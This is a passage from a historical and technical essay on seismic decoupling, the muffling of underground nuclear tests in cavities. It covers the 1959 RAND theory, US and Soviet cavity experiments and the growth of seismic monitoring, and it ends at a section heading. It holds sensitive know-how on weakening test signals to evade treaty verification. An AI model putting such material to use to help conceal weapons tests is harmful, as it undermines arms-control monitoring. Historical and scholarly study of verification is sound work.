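The idea of decoupling was five years old when Romney told Congress in 1963 that it could weaken a seismic signal by a factor of 200. Albert Latter had brought it into the test-ban debate at the start of 1959 with a larger figure, 300. The argument for that figure is short and relies mostly on school physics and one result from the theory of elastic solids.

### Who thought of it

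According to Barth, Teller suggested that scientists at RAND work out how a state could conceal underground explosions, and they began in 1958. Latter, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan set out the theory in a RAND report of March 1959, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and in a journal paper two years later. In 2005, *Forum on Physics & Society*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, described decoupling as an invention of physicists who opposed limits on testing.

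An earlier, simpler version of the idea appeared in the spring of 1958 in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, by Brown and Bethe, one of whom wanted a test ban. They wrote that a large chamber might cut the seismic energy at great distances by a factor of ten, so a 5 kt test might look like half a kiloton. They expected the digging to be costly and thought concealment would be much harder at 50 kt. Their paper was an appendix to the report of Bethe's panel, and *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists it among the papers that went to the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy.

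So Teller was unfair to complain that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. The appendix is also awkward for the American side. Brown was in Geneva that summer when the experts designed their network without discussing how a tester might weaken the seismic signal, although he already knew one way to do it. He may have thought a tenfold reduction at great expense too minor to raise.

### Why a cavity weakens the signal

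In a tamped explosion, the rock next to the bomb melts, and the rock beyond it is crushed and permanently pushed outward. Rock stressed beyond its strength behaves somewhat like a liquid. *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions*, a 1960 RAND study by Mathews, McMillan, Latter and Martinelli, points out that a liquid transmits pressure almost undiminished, which causes large movements far from the source. The rock behaves elastically, springing back once the pressure is gone, only at a distance where the stress has fallen low enough.

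A seismic station thousands of kilometres away receives mainly low-frequency waves, because the Earth filters out the rest. In the RAND theory, the size of these waves depends only on how much the explosion permanently increases the volume of an imaginary sphere around the bomb, wide enough to enclose all the damaged rock. The size of the waves is proportional to this increase.

In the 1.7 kt Rainier test, for example, instruments 110 metres from the explosion recorded that the rock had moved outward by 15 centimetres. A sphere with a radius of 110 metres has a surface area of about 152,000 square metres, so its volume grew by about 23,000 cubic metres, or 13,000 per kiloton.

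Now suppose that the tester fires the same bomb in a large cavity. According to the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by American scientists for the US government, most of the energy then goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the cavity. Once the gas has settled, its pressure is

P = (γ − 1) W / V

where W is the energy released, V the volume of the cavity, and γ a number that describes how the hot gas stores energy. Doubling the volume halves the pressure.

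If the pressure is low enough, the wall stays elastic. In that case a cavity of radius a swells until its wall has moved outward by Pa / 4μ, where μ is the stiffness of the rock against shearing. Multiplying this by the area of the wall, 4πa², gives the added volume:

swelling = πa³P / μ

The cavity's own volume is V = 4πa³/3, so the swelling is three-quarters of PV/μ. The formula for the pressure says that PV equals (γ − 1)W. Putting the two together:

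swelling = 3(γ − 1)W / 4μ

Once the cavity is big enough to keep its wall elastic, making it bigger doesn't weaken the signal further. A larger cavity has a lower pressure but more wall for the pressure to push on, and the two effects cancel. The signal is also directly proportional to the yield.

In early 1959 Killian asked a panel of scientists under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner to review the seismic problem, and the panel supplied numbers for this formula. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* assumed a hard rock with a density of 2 (twice that of water) and a wave speed of 5 km per second. For ordinary rock, that implies a stiffness of about 17 billion pascals. The panel's figures for pressure and volume imply that γ − 1 is about 0.18. The swelling is then about 34 cubic metres per kiloton, compared with 13,000 for Rainier, a ratio of close to 400.

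This rough calculation falls between the published estimates of 300, from Latter's RAND group, and 700, from the Berkner panel, on which Latter also sat. Both estimates date from the same month and start from Rainier, yet they differ by more than a factor of two, so nobody should have read the 300 as a precise figure.

### Volume, depth and frequency

The cavity must be large enough to keep the pressure below what the rock can withstand. Rearranging the formula for pressure gives the required volume, V = (γ − 1)W / P. A yield twenty times larger requires twenty times the volume, or a little under three times the diameter if the cavity is a sphere.

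The cavity wall can bear more pressure at greater depth, because the weight of the overlying rock squeezes the surrounding ground and holds its cracks shut against the outward push of the gas. A deeper cavity can therefore be smaller. Berkner's panel assumed 50 atmospheres, about the pressure under 250 metres of rock, and calculated that 1 kt would need 150,000 cubic metres, a sphere 66 metres across. The RAND group assumed salt at a depth of about a kilometre. It kept the average pressure to half that of the overlying rock, partly to allow for a brief spike when the shock wave bounces off the wall, and arrived at 70,000 cubic metres, a sphere about 51 metres across.

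Depth helps only up to a point. Brown and Bethe noted that a deep cave has to be smaller than a shallow one to stand up. The rock around a deep cavity also begins to flow inward during excavation, but Mathews and McMillan concluded that this made no difference to decoupling as long as the cavity was large enough for the yield. For smaller cavities, they found that the effect of the flow depended on how salt behaves under stress, and they wanted better measurements.

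The decoupling factor also depends on the frequency of the wave. At low frequencies the signals from a tamped explosion and a cavity explosion both grow in proportion to frequency, so the ratio between them stays the same. The tamped signal stops growing at a lower frequency, about 4 cycles per second for Rainier, because its source is the whole zone of damaged rock, which is far wider than the cavity. The cavity's signal keeps growing above that frequency, so the ratio falls. At 10 cycles per second the panel cut its factor for a 1 kt explosion from 700 to 350.

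*Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt* (Heusinkveld, 1981), a later study from the Livermore weapons laboratory, describes the same limit. The permanent swelling predicts the signal well only up to frequencies near those of the cavity, and has little effect on it at higher frequencies.

Waves of 10 cycles per second fade quickly as they travel, and the panel expected stations more than 2,000 km away to easily receive only waves below 1 cycle per second. A network of stations about 170 km apart could use the higher frequencies. Decoupling therefore works best against a distant network, and stations inside the country can recover part of the signal that decoupling removes. In 1959 they would not have recovered enough, since the panel calculated that even with the closer stations, a 350 kt explosion could pass for one of 1 kt.

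### What 300 and 10 meant for the network

The panel's report to Killian included the calculated factor of 700, but its general conclusion was that a tester could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". The ten came from comparing two shots of about the same yield in the Hardtack II series. Evans had produced a signal ten times weaker than Tamalpais, although nobody had tried to muffle it. Richards and Zavales describe the panel as less pessimistic than Latter, which is true of its general conclusion. But ten was the reduction that an actual explosion seemed to support, and the panel added that a much greater one was possible in principle.

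Dividing the wave's amplitude by 10 lowers the magnitude by 1, and dividing it by 300 lowers the magnitude by about 2.5. American officials put the magnitude of a tamped 20 kt explosion in Nevada at 4.75, the level above which they expected the network to work. If decoupled, the same explosion would have registered 3.75 with Berkner's factor of 10 and about 2.25 with Latter's factor of 300.

To reach magnitude 4.75 in a cavity, a test would need a yield that would produce magnitude 5.75 or 7.25 if tamped. If each tenfold increase in yield adds one unit of magnitude, those yields are 200 kt and 6,000 kt. The larger figure has little practical meaning, because a 6,000 kt explosion would need a cavity of some 420 million cubic metres by the RAND rule, a sphere more than 900 metres across.

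The largest test a country could hide therefore depended on the size of the cavity it could build, not on the strength of the signal. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, said that construction engineers thought cavities for explosions of up to 100 kt feasible, a judgment others would dispute. A tamped 100 kt explosion would have a magnitude of about 5.45. Berkner's tenfold reduction in the signal lowers that to 4.45, below the network's limit of 4.75. Either Latter's decoupling factor or Berkner's more cautious one would hide the largest test that anyone claimed a cavity could hold, so it hardly mattered which was right.

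If a network could identify tamped explosions of 1 kt, a decoupling factor of ten would still hide tests of up to 10 kt, and a factor of 300 would hide any test that fits in a cavity. Better seismographs could therefore shrink the problem a great deal if the true factor was near ten, but much less if it was near 300.

### Two meanings of "factor"

The term "decoupling factor" sometimes means the reduction in the seismic wave's amplitude and sometimes the reduction in the explosion's apparent yield. Richards and Zavales, for example, report the panel's factor of ten as a reduction in apparent yield, whereas the panel was describing the seismic signal.

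The two agree only if amplitude grows in proportion to yield, so that ten times the yield adds exactly one unit of magnitude. There was a case for assuming this in 1959. *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and Teller, 1959) reported that observed signals were roughly proportional to the energy released, and offered a simple model to explain it. The American formula at Geneva, M = 3.65 + log Y, also has a slope of one. The Soviet formula had a slope of two-thirds, and the later formula for Balapan has a slope of 0.75.

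With a smaller slope, a given loss of magnitude corresponds to a bigger loss of apparent yield. To convert, divide the loss of magnitude by the slope and raise ten to the result:

| Magnitude gained per tenfold yield | Loss of apparent yield if the wave is 10 times smaller | Loss of apparent yield if the wave is 300 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (American formula, 1959) | 10 times | 300 times |
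| 0.75 (Balapan, 1992) | about 22 times | about 2,000 times |
| 2/3 (Soviet formula, 1959) | about 32 times | about 5,200 times |

The Soviet formula made tamped explosions look easier to detect, but it also meant that the same amount of muffling multiplied the yield a cheat could hide by a larger factor. When the slope is less than one, the signal from an elastic cavity still grows in proportion to yield, while the tamped signal grows more slowly, so the amplitude factor shrinks as the yield goes up. With a slope of 0.75, it would be about a third as large at 100 kt as at 1 kt. The 2,000 and 5,200 in the table are conversions of a fixed amplitude factor of 300, so they are not forecasts for large explosions.

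Brown and Bethe's 1958 factor of ten differed from these because it applied to the energy of the waves. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a tenfold cut in energy makes the amplitude only about three times smaller. Their example nevertheless cut the apparent yield tenfold, with a 5 kt test that looked like 0.5 kt.

Latter's factor of 300 compares a cavity in salt or hard rock with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, so it includes any difference between the rocks as well as the effect of the cavity. When experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 gave a factor of about 120 for salt against salt, Latter kept his 300 and concluded that a tamped explosion in salt must produce signals two or three times weaker than one in tuff. Gnome, the 1961 test in salt, removed the main support for keeping the factor at 300. Its 3 kt explosion produced considerably stronger signals than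 Logan's 5 kt explosion in tuff, although some of the difference came from the ground the waves crossed on their way to the stations.

### The argument at Geneva

The Americans had to decide whether to raise decoupling with the Soviets. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* (1959), written to his successor as Eisenhower's science adviser, Killian proposed discussing the "Latter Hole" at the test-ban talks. He also argued that the talks were worth continuing despite their difficulties, and that test monitoring might offer a better chance of a sound agreement than any other part of arms control.

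Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Technical Working Group 2 late that year. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Fedorov at first refused to discuss it. When the Americans insisted, his colleagues attacked the mathematics. The seismologist Konstantin Goubkin concluded that a big cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen the signal.

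Sadovsky's suggestion is partly right, though it is unclear whether he knew this. Heusinkveld's computer calculations show that a very small hole, about 2 metres in radius for 1 kt, increases the signal somewhat. But at a radius of 20 metres, the calculated signal is about a hundred times weaker than that of a tamped explosion, and the theory was about cavities at least that large.

Fedorov then questioned the motives of Latter, who had published his opposition to a test ban in a book with Teller. He asked Fisk whether Latter had come to help end testing or to keep it from ending. The question was a fair one about Latter, but it did not weaken the case for decoupling, because Bethe, who wanted the treaty, was defending the same theory and had described a version of it before RAND did.

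The British reported that small TNT explosions in cavities, fired that summer, seemed to support the theory. Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Barth, working from the transcripts, writes that the Soviet side rejected the theory as speculation and "an act of faith". Richards and Zavales report a milder reply, that it was valid on paper but unproven in practice. The two accounts may be compatible, since a scientist can accept a calculation and still call it a leap of faith to base policy on it. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, Brown told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the meeting had not narrowed the gap on any technical item of substance, which doesn't suggest that the Americans heard much of a concession. The scientists also failed to agree on any way to counter decoupling.

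Soviet delegates also questioned American motives, asking why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend time and money finding ways to get round it. But nobody can design a reliable control system without asking how a cheat would beat it, and Humphrey's committee had put that question to American seismologists before the first conference. Still, the Soviet suspicion had some basis, because the search at RAND began at the suggestion of a man who wanted testing to continue, and he and his allies had every reason to stop looking once they had found an objection.

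### What the theory could settle without a test

The central result was hard to dispute. If the cavity wall stays elastic, the energy of the bomb and the stiffness of the rock determine the swelling, which is far smaller than around a tamped explosion. No Soviet delegate seems to have produced a calculation that showed otherwise. Goubkin's claim that decoupling had no effect would have required the wall to fail even at low pressure.

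The Berkner panel was more candid in secret than American officials were in public about whether real rock would stay elastic. Its report said its members were "entirely ignorant on the occurrence of cracks in rock". If gas pressure opened cracks in the wall, the cavity would expand much more and the signal would grow in proportion. The panel did not know how much pressure rock could take before it deformed. It had not studied surface waves, which might reveal a decoupled test, or shocks in the gas. It also acknowledged as a paradox that the theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than the one that open-air explosions of the same yield had actually produced, although an open-air explosion has, in effect, no cavity wall.

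Most of these gaps led the theory to underestimate the signal. Cracks, shocks and permanent deformation would all strengthen it, so Latter's factor of 300 was closer to the best a cheat could hope for than to what he should expect. The panel did not appear to treat 300 as a planning figure. It asked for a long series of trials with chemical explosives, followed by full-scale nuclear shots, which it thought were the only way to finally verify the theory.

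That requirement was awkward in 1959 because the three powers had stopped testing while they negotiated, and the Americans could not fully check an objection to the treaty without setting off the kind of explosion it was meant to end. According to notes in a collection of nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, Brown preferred a correct answer in a year to an uncertain one in a month. He did not doubt that a large enough hole would work, but he wanted to know whether anyone could make one, what it would cost, and what would happen once the rock stopped behaving elastically.

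A sound calculation that decoupling could work was enough to undermine the claim that a network would catch every test above 20 kt. The Soviets correctly replied that nobody had made decoupling work, but this couldn't restore the guarantee of detection. Hiding a 300 kt test would also have required rock that behaved as assumed and a cavity of some 20 million cubic metres that no one noticed. Officials who repeated the factor of 300 as if it described a Soviet capability had evidence only that decoupling couldn't be ruled out.

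Judged by the criteria for moving the goalposts, the Americans acted fairly well. They raised decoupling because of a new calculation, and neither side had yet built anything that met the earlier standard. They already knew of decoupling as a costly way to hide a few kilotons, but the RAND theory suggested it might hide hundreds. They did not say how much decoupling they would accept. The Berkner panel asked for experiments to find the true factor but did not name a value below which they would drop the objection. In January 1960 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that a growing minority in the United States believed no detection system would ever be perfect and that the task was to balance risks. People who held that view needed only a rough value for the factor, along with the chance that a cavity would go unnoticed.

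## The decoupling experiments

Project Cowboy, the first American experiment on decoupling, began on 17 December 1959, while the scientists in Geneva were failing to agree on the theory. The moratorium ruled out nuclear tests, so the engineers used chemical explosives. Over the next seventeen years the United States and the Soviet Union each ran a series of chemical tests and then set off a nuclear device in a large air-filled cavity.

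### Cowboy

The engineers used two spherical cavities about 240 metres down in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. One had a radius of 6 feet (1.8 metres) and the other 15 feet (4.6 metres). By March 1960 they had fired eight charges in the cavities and nine tamped charges in holes nearby, ranging from 20 to about 1,900 pounds. The waves from both kinds of shot crossed the same salt, so the engineers could attribute any difference in the waves from charges of equal size to the cavity.

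*Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey, 1960) reports the measurements that Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, made inside the mine. The theory relies on the permanent outward movement of the rock, but this was about 0.01 inch or less, too small for Murphey's team to measure reliably. Two gauges at the same spot gave 0.008 and 0.038 inch. Murphey had to work instead from the brief movement of the salt as the wave passed.

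One pair of 500-pound shots shows his method. About 110 metres from the charge, the salt's peak speed was 7.3 times lower for the cavity shot than for the tamped one, and its peak displacement was 23 times smaller. The displacement ratio is larger because the tamped shot's pulse lasted about three times as long (23 / 7.3 = 3.2). Distant stations receive mostly slow waves, whose strength depends on how far the ground moves multiplied by how long the movement lasts. Multiplying the displacement ratio by 3.2 again therefore gives a decoupling factor of about 72 for distant stations. Measurements closer to the same two shots gave factors between 91 and 138, and Murphey settled on 40 to 100 for the series.

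Seismographs on the surface recorded a similar reduction. Herbst, Werth and Springer (1961), in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, analysed records from 4 to 7 km away and found a decoupling factor of 100. Adams and Allen (1960), in *Project Cowboy*, also measured a factor of 100, against a prediction of 132, as long as the average gas pressure in the cavity was at most about a fifth of the pressure of the overlying rock.

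The engineers also overfilled the smaller cavity, so that the wall no longer behaved elastically. Even when the gas reached six times the pressure of the overlying rock, Adams and Allen found a decoupling factor of 20. Herbst and colleagues measured factors of 10 and 30 in overfilled cavities. A country could therefore cheat with a cavity far too small for its device and still lower the explosion's seismic magnitude by a whole unit. Berkner's panel had worried about whether gas pressure would crack the rock. Murphey concluded from the overfilled shots that the wall cracked, but not seriously until the gas pressure was well above the weight of the rock.

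Cowboy compared decoupled shots in salt with tamped shots in salt, whereas Latter's decoupling factor of 300 was relative to a tamped shot in tuff. Herbst and colleagues therefore considered Cowboy's factor of 100 consistent with Latter's. Cowboy could not check the extra factor of three because all its shots were in salt, and after Gnome, 100 was the better estimate.

Murphey warned against applying even the factor of 100 to nuclear weapons. The largest cavity charge was under a ton. A tamped nuclear device starts at a far higher pressure than a chemical one, and that pressure rises with its yield, so nobody could simply scale up the chemical results. A nuclear device would also push on the cavity wall differently. Like Berkner's panel, he recommended nuclear tests as the only way to find the real factor.

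### The Soviet tests in limestone

In the summer of 1960, months after calling decoupling unproven in practice, the Soviet Union ran a similar experiment in a uranium mine in Kirgizia. *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996), a joint American and Russian study, describes 22 chemical explosions of 0.1 to 6 tons, 290 metres down in hard limestone. Ten were tamped and twelve were in excavated chambers. Three of the chambers were spheres, the largest 4.9 metres in radius, and two were long and narrow.

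A one-ton charge in a sphere 2.9 metres in radius moved the ground about a tenth as much as a tamped one-ton charge. This tenfold reduction understates what decoupling can do in limestone, because the chamber was somewhat too small for the charge and the ratio is for peak displacement within 250 metres. At Cowboy, that ratio was lower than the ratio for distant stations.

The tests in long chambers showed, as Cowboy could not, that a chamber six or more times as long as it was wide muffled an explosion's low-frequency waves as well as a sphere of about the same volume. This makes cheating easier, since miners can dig a wide tunnel more easily than a huge sphere. The Soviet government therefore had its own evidence that decoupling worked while the test-ban talks were still going on, but Russian scientists began publishing details only in the 1990s.

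### Salmon and Sterling

After testing resumed, the United States tried decoupling with a nuclear device in Project Dribble, a slow and expensive part of Vela Uniform, at the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi. The engineers made the cavity with a bomb instead of mining it. On 22 October 1964 they fired Salmon, a tamped 5.3 kt device 828 metres underground, which left a cavity about 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 they fired Sterling, a device of about 380 tons, in the centre of that cavity.

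Davis (1968), in *Analysis of Ground Motion and Containment, Sterling Event*, records that weapons scientists had predicted a decoupling factor between 20 and 160, depending on how badly Salmon had damaged the surrounding salt. The theoretical range was this wide even though the device was known and engineers had drilled into the cavity and examined it.

Borcherdt, Healy and colleagues (1967), in *Seismic Measurements of Explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi*, recorded both explosions from nearly the same places. At 1 to 5 Hz, the frequencies that dominate signals at distant stations, Salmon's waves were about 1,000 times larger than Sterling's. Most of that difference came from the cavity, but Salmon also had about 14 times the yield. If amplitude grows in proportion to yield, the decoupling factor is about 1,000 / 14, or roughly 70. Springer and colleagues published a factor of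 72 in 1968, and Denny and Goodman (1990), in *A case study of the seismic source function*, confirmed it after reworking the data from both shots.

The engineers had also fired a tamped chemical charge of about 2 tons in the same dome. Between 1 and 5 Hz, its waves were about as large as those from Sterling, a 380-ton nuclear explosion. The type of explosive accounts for part of this difference in yield, since Heusinkveld calculated that a tamped chemical charge in salt gives about twice the low-frequency signal of a nuclear device of equal energy. The same correction would reduce Cowboy's decoupling factor of 100 to about 50, so the chemical and nuclear results agree fairly well.

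Other analyses of Sterling gave different numbers, mainly because the factor depends on frequency. Davis compared the two shots at stations 18 and 32 km away and found a factor of about 200 between 2 and 5 Hz, about 50 at 0.4 Hz and about 15 at 29 Hz. Theory predicts the fall at high frequencies. The difference between 200 and 72 is harder to explain, but Davis used a different rule to scale Salmon's signal down to Sterling's yield, which probably accounts for much of it. Dividing the raw ratio of 1,000 by 5 instead of 14 would give 200.

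Blandford and Woolson (1979), in *Experimental spectral analysis of SALMON/STERLING decoupling*, separated the types of wave recorded at one station 27 km away. At 25 Hz, Salmon's P-waves were only about 17 times larger than Sterling's, while its surface waves were about 100 times larger. Both ratios are larger than the decoupling factors because Salmon's yield was 5.3 kt and Sterling's was 0.38 kt. The study suggested that the cavity muffled high frequencies least in waves that left the explosion steeply downward. These waves travel farthest through the Earth, so this would help distant stations detect a decoupled test.

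Denny and Goodman disagreed. Using the five stations that had recorded both shots, they found that the cavity weakened P-waves and surface waves equally at each frequency. Using five stations makes their case somewhat stronger, because a single station's records can reflect the rock beneath it. The dispute over high frequencies does not affect the decoupling factor of about 70 at low frequencies.

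Sterling's cavity had a volume of about 20,600 cubic metres for a 0.38 kt explosion, or 54,000 cubic metres per kiloton. RAND had called for 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton at a depth of about a kilometre, so by that rule the cavity was somewhat too small. Denny and Goodman concluded that the shortfall mattered little, and that full decoupling in a cavity made by an explosion would give a decoupling factor only slightly above 72.

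Heusinkveld's computer model matched Salmon's ground movements only when he gave salt a quarter of its laboratory strength. With that strength, the model gave Sterling a decoupling factor of 108, while he put the measured value at about 54. He then halved the strength again, reasoning that salt near a cavity weakens as it slowly flows inward, and the model gave 65. The weakening is plausible, but a model that needs this adjustment cannot reliably predict the factor for a cavity in another kind of rock.

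### Azgir

The Soviet Union set off a similar pair of explosions at Azgir, in a salt dome north of the Caspian Sea. Adushkin, Kitov and Sultanov (1992), in *Experimental Results of USSR Nuclear Explosion Decoupling Measurements*, say that a tamped nuclear shot on 22 December 1971 left a nearly spherical cavity about 38 metres in radius, 987 metres underground. The cavity's volume was about eleven times that of Salmon's, which suggests that the shot had a yield of roughly 60 kt if the two salts behaved alike. On 29 March 1976 Soviet scientists fired a second device in the cavity, and the published figures imply that its yield was about 8 kt.

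The second shot was only partly decoupled because it was too powerful for the cavity, which had about 29,000 cubic metres per kiloton, roughly half of Sterling's figure and well below RAND's 70,000. The Soviet scientists reported that decoupling reduced the apparent yield by a factor of about 30, since the 8 kt explosion produced waves like those of a tamped 0.27 kt explosion. They assumed that amplitude grows as yield to the power of 0.75 or 0.8, and on that basis the waves were only about 13 to 15 times smaller than those of a tamped 8 kt explosion.

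The overfilled cavity explains only part of the shortfall. Glenn (1993), in *Comparing U.S. and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt*, found that Azgir's decoupling factor was about a quarter of what American experience predicted, though it fitted the American chemical tests. Damaged salt around the cavity wall would explain the result, but Glenn could not say why the first explosion would have damaged the salt at Azgir and not in Mississippi. With only two pairs of nuclear tests, nobody knows which result is typical. A tester who copied Sterling could get a signal several times stronger than planned.

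Sterling's waves were too weak for anyone to record beyond 240 km. Stations as far as 4,300 km away recorded the Azgir shot, even though Soviet instruments of the time were poor at picking up the high frequencies that are relatively strong in a cavity explosion's signal. Adushkin and colleagues give it an average magnitude of 4.35, from four stations whose readings ranged from 3.99 to 4.75. The International Seismological Centre, which collects readings from observatories around the world, put the event about 350 km from its true position, and it was recorded as an earthquake. The partly decoupled 8 kt test was easy enough to detect, but the ordinary reporting system of 1976 did not identify it as an explosion. Nobody was looking for a hidden test there, so the error shows less about what a dedicated monitoring network would have done.

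### The factor over time

The table gives the main estimates and measurements. The factor is the reduction in wave amplitude unless the entry says otherwise.

| Date | Source | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's RAND group | 300 | Calculation, salt cavity against tamped shot in tuff |
| 1959 | Berkner's panel | about 10 | Two Nevada shots, neither designed to muffle the signal |
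| 1960 | Cowboy | about 100 | Chemical charges in salt |
| 1960 | Kirgizia | about 10 | One-ton chemical charge in limestone, peak displacement nearby |
| 1963 | Romney's testimony | 200 | Statement to Congress |
| 1966 | Sterling | about 70 | Nuclear, 0.38 kt in salt |
| 1976 | Azgir | 13 to 15 (30 in apparent yield) | Nuclear, about 8 kt in salt, overfilled cavity |
| 2012 | National Academies | 20 to 40 | Estimate for rock |

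The later results fell between the Berkner panel's minimum of ten and its figure of 700 for an ideal cavity. Romney's 200 is harder to defend, because Cowboy and Gnome had already pointed to about 100 when he testified in March 1963. His number was still lower than Latter's from 1959, so this looks more like slowness to accept new data than a higher standard of proof.

The experiments partly settled the argument of 1959. Decoupling was real, as the Americans had said, but its effect was about a quarter of their famous figure. Sterling took place three years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty, too late to help the negotiators. Washington had never said how low the factor would have to be for it to drop its objection, so neither side had to change its position. Critics of a ban could stress that Sterling had proved Latter right, and supporters could stress that it had cut his number.

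The decoupling factor of 70 lowers an explosion's magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85. By the formula for Balapan, tamped explosions of 1 kt and 10 kt have magnitudes of 4.45 and 5.20. Decoupling lowers these magnitudes to about 2.6 and 3.35. With Latter's factor of 300, they would have fallen to about 2.0 and 2.7.

Decoupling makes a test much harder to identify because small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones. If a signal is 70 times weaker, about 70 times as many earthquakes are at least as large. For a 1 kt explosion at Balapan, the number rises from about 2,700 a year worldwide to about 190,000, although many of these would be too deep, or in the wrong place, to be a test.

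The magnitude of 3.35 for a 10 kt test probably makes cheating look easier than it would be, because the decoupling factor shrinks as the yield goes up. If the factor was 70 at Sterling's 0.38 kt, it would be about 30 at 10 kt, and the magnitude would be about 3.7. The National Academies' range of 20 to 40 for rock gives magnitudes of 3.6 to 3.9. These figures also combine a decoupling factor measured in salt with magnitudes measured in the hard rock of Balapan.

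### What the experiments left open

Neither pair of nuclear explosions showed that a state could decouple a test in secret. Salmon and Sterling were part of an open research programme, and each country made its cavity with a tamped explosion much stronger than the muffled one that followed, about 14 times stronger for Sterling and perhaps seven times for Azgir. A state that made a cavity this way after a treaty took effect would reveal the violation with the first explosion. It could avoid this only by using a cavity left over from earlier testing, and other states would probably know where those cavities were.

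The alternative is to mine the cavity, as the engineers did at Cowboy and in Kirgizia. The largest of those chambers was about 500 cubic metres. By RAND's rule, a fully decoupled 5 kt test would need a sphere about 87 metres across, or 350,000 cubic metres, which is 700 times the volume of the largest chamber. None of these experiments showed that miners could dig a room that size at the necessary depth, keep it standing and dispose of the rock without anyone noticing.

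It is also uncertain how well a large mined cavity would muffle an explosion. In Heusinkveld's calculations, a cavity made by an explosion gave a somewhat weaker signal than a mined one of the same size, possibly because the first blast had left the surrounding salt under extra pressure. But he did not know how much the blast would have weakened the wall, so he drew no firm conclusion. The measurements from Azgir, where the wall seems to have been damaged, suggest instead that a cavity made by an explosion gives a stronger signal than a mined one.

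Both nuclear pairs were also in salt, and salt domes exist only in some places. The hard-rock tests in Kirgizia used chemical charges of a few tons at most. Some thirty years after Sterling, with negotiators close to a total ban, Murphy and colleagues still called the experimental data too sparse and uncertain to settle how cavity size and shape affect the signal. By then seismologists had far better instruments for detecting weak signals from any source.

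## What seismic networks achieved, from Project Vela to today

Many of those instruments go back to the report that Lloyd Berkner's panel gave the US government in March 1959. Its pages on decoupling were discouraging, but much of the report was a plan for improving seismology, which only a few tens of institutions then practised. They kept their records on paper that outsiders rarely saw, and no instrument could record both strong and weak signals.

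Richards and Zavales estimate that the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology before 1960. The panel recommended about $18 million a year, some 25 times as much, plus $12 million in each of two years for research explosions. The government spent about as much on seismology as the panel had recommended.

The panel wanted each array to have 100 seismometers instead of the 10 that the Geneva experts had planned. An array combines the records of many instruments, shifting them in time so that a wave from a chosen direction lines up. The wave then adds up fully while random noise partly cancels, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of instruments. Going from 10 to 100 would improve it by a factor of up to 3.2. After Hardtack II, the Americans had decided that the first jolt must be three times as strong as the noise instead of twice. The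 larger arrays would have more than offset this stricter requirement.

The panel also proposed unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, and expected them to identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt. The report that gave decoupling official recognition also said that a better network could monitor tamped explosions far smaller than 20 kt.

### Project Vela

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency started Project Vela in 1959 to carry out this research. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them outside the United States. Every station recorded continuously and in the same format, so seismologists could compare records from different countries without first correcting for differences between instruments. The network's earthquake data also helped establish that the Earth's surface is made of moving plates.

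Vela's planners decided to build seven small arrays in the United States to detect Soviet tests, following the Geneva specification. By 1962 the one at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, seemed able to detect a magnitude 4 event, which analysts then equated with 1 kt, from more than 3,200 km away. They thought they could reliably distinguish explosions from earthquakes only at about 5 kt and above. The Geneva experts had given the same figure for their whole network in 1958, and the Americans had withdrawn it a few months later. Other researchers found that placing a seismometer in a deep borehole improved the signal-to-noise ratio by five to ten times.

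The programme also included small nuclear explosions, which the engineers had to postpone because the two sides couldn't agree on safeguards. The Soviet Union wanted to ensure that these shots would not serve as weapons tests. The worry was reasonable, since the Defense Department planned to combine the shots with experiments on the effects of nuclear weapons.

Project Vela continued well beyond the negotiations it was meant to support. In *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification*, Jih (2024) credits the Defense Department's programme with providing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations. The Defense Department transferred the work to the Department of Energy in 1994.

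### Good and bad news in 1961 and 1962

On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, at Semipalatinsk. Six stations of the new worldwide network and one in Sweden recorded it, at a magnitude of about 4.8, and analysts apparently recognised it as an underground nuclear explosion. Few people heard of this, and when supporters of a ban praised the quick detection of a larger Soviet test the following February, most or all of them thought it was the first Soviet underground test.

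Gnome, the American explosion in salt that December, gave mixed results. Its signals were unexpectedly strong and reached stations as far away as Japan and Sweden. They gave the Americans their first clear evidence that the relationship between magnitude and yield could vary greatly from region to region.

Gnome also showed how badly analysts could misplace an explosion. To locate an event, they compare the arrival times of its waves with the times expected for a standard Earth. If the waves travel faster or slower than expected, the calculation can wrongly shift the source sideways or downward to fit the arrival times. This error placed Gnome, which was only 350 metres down, at a depth of 130 km. It also moved the estimated location so far sideways that the true site lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under the Soviet proposal. Richards and Zavales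 say that results like these led many people to lose confidence in seismology as a way to verify a ban.

Researchers found two more difficulties. The same explosion could send out signals of quite different strength in different directions. A test in loose alluvium gave a signal only a seventh as strong as one in tuff and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite, although the alluvium test would probably leave a visible hollow at the surface.

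Meanwhile, the earthquake problem was shrinking. Better data lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170 a year, and the number above 4.75 to about 40.

### From the first jolt to two magnitudes

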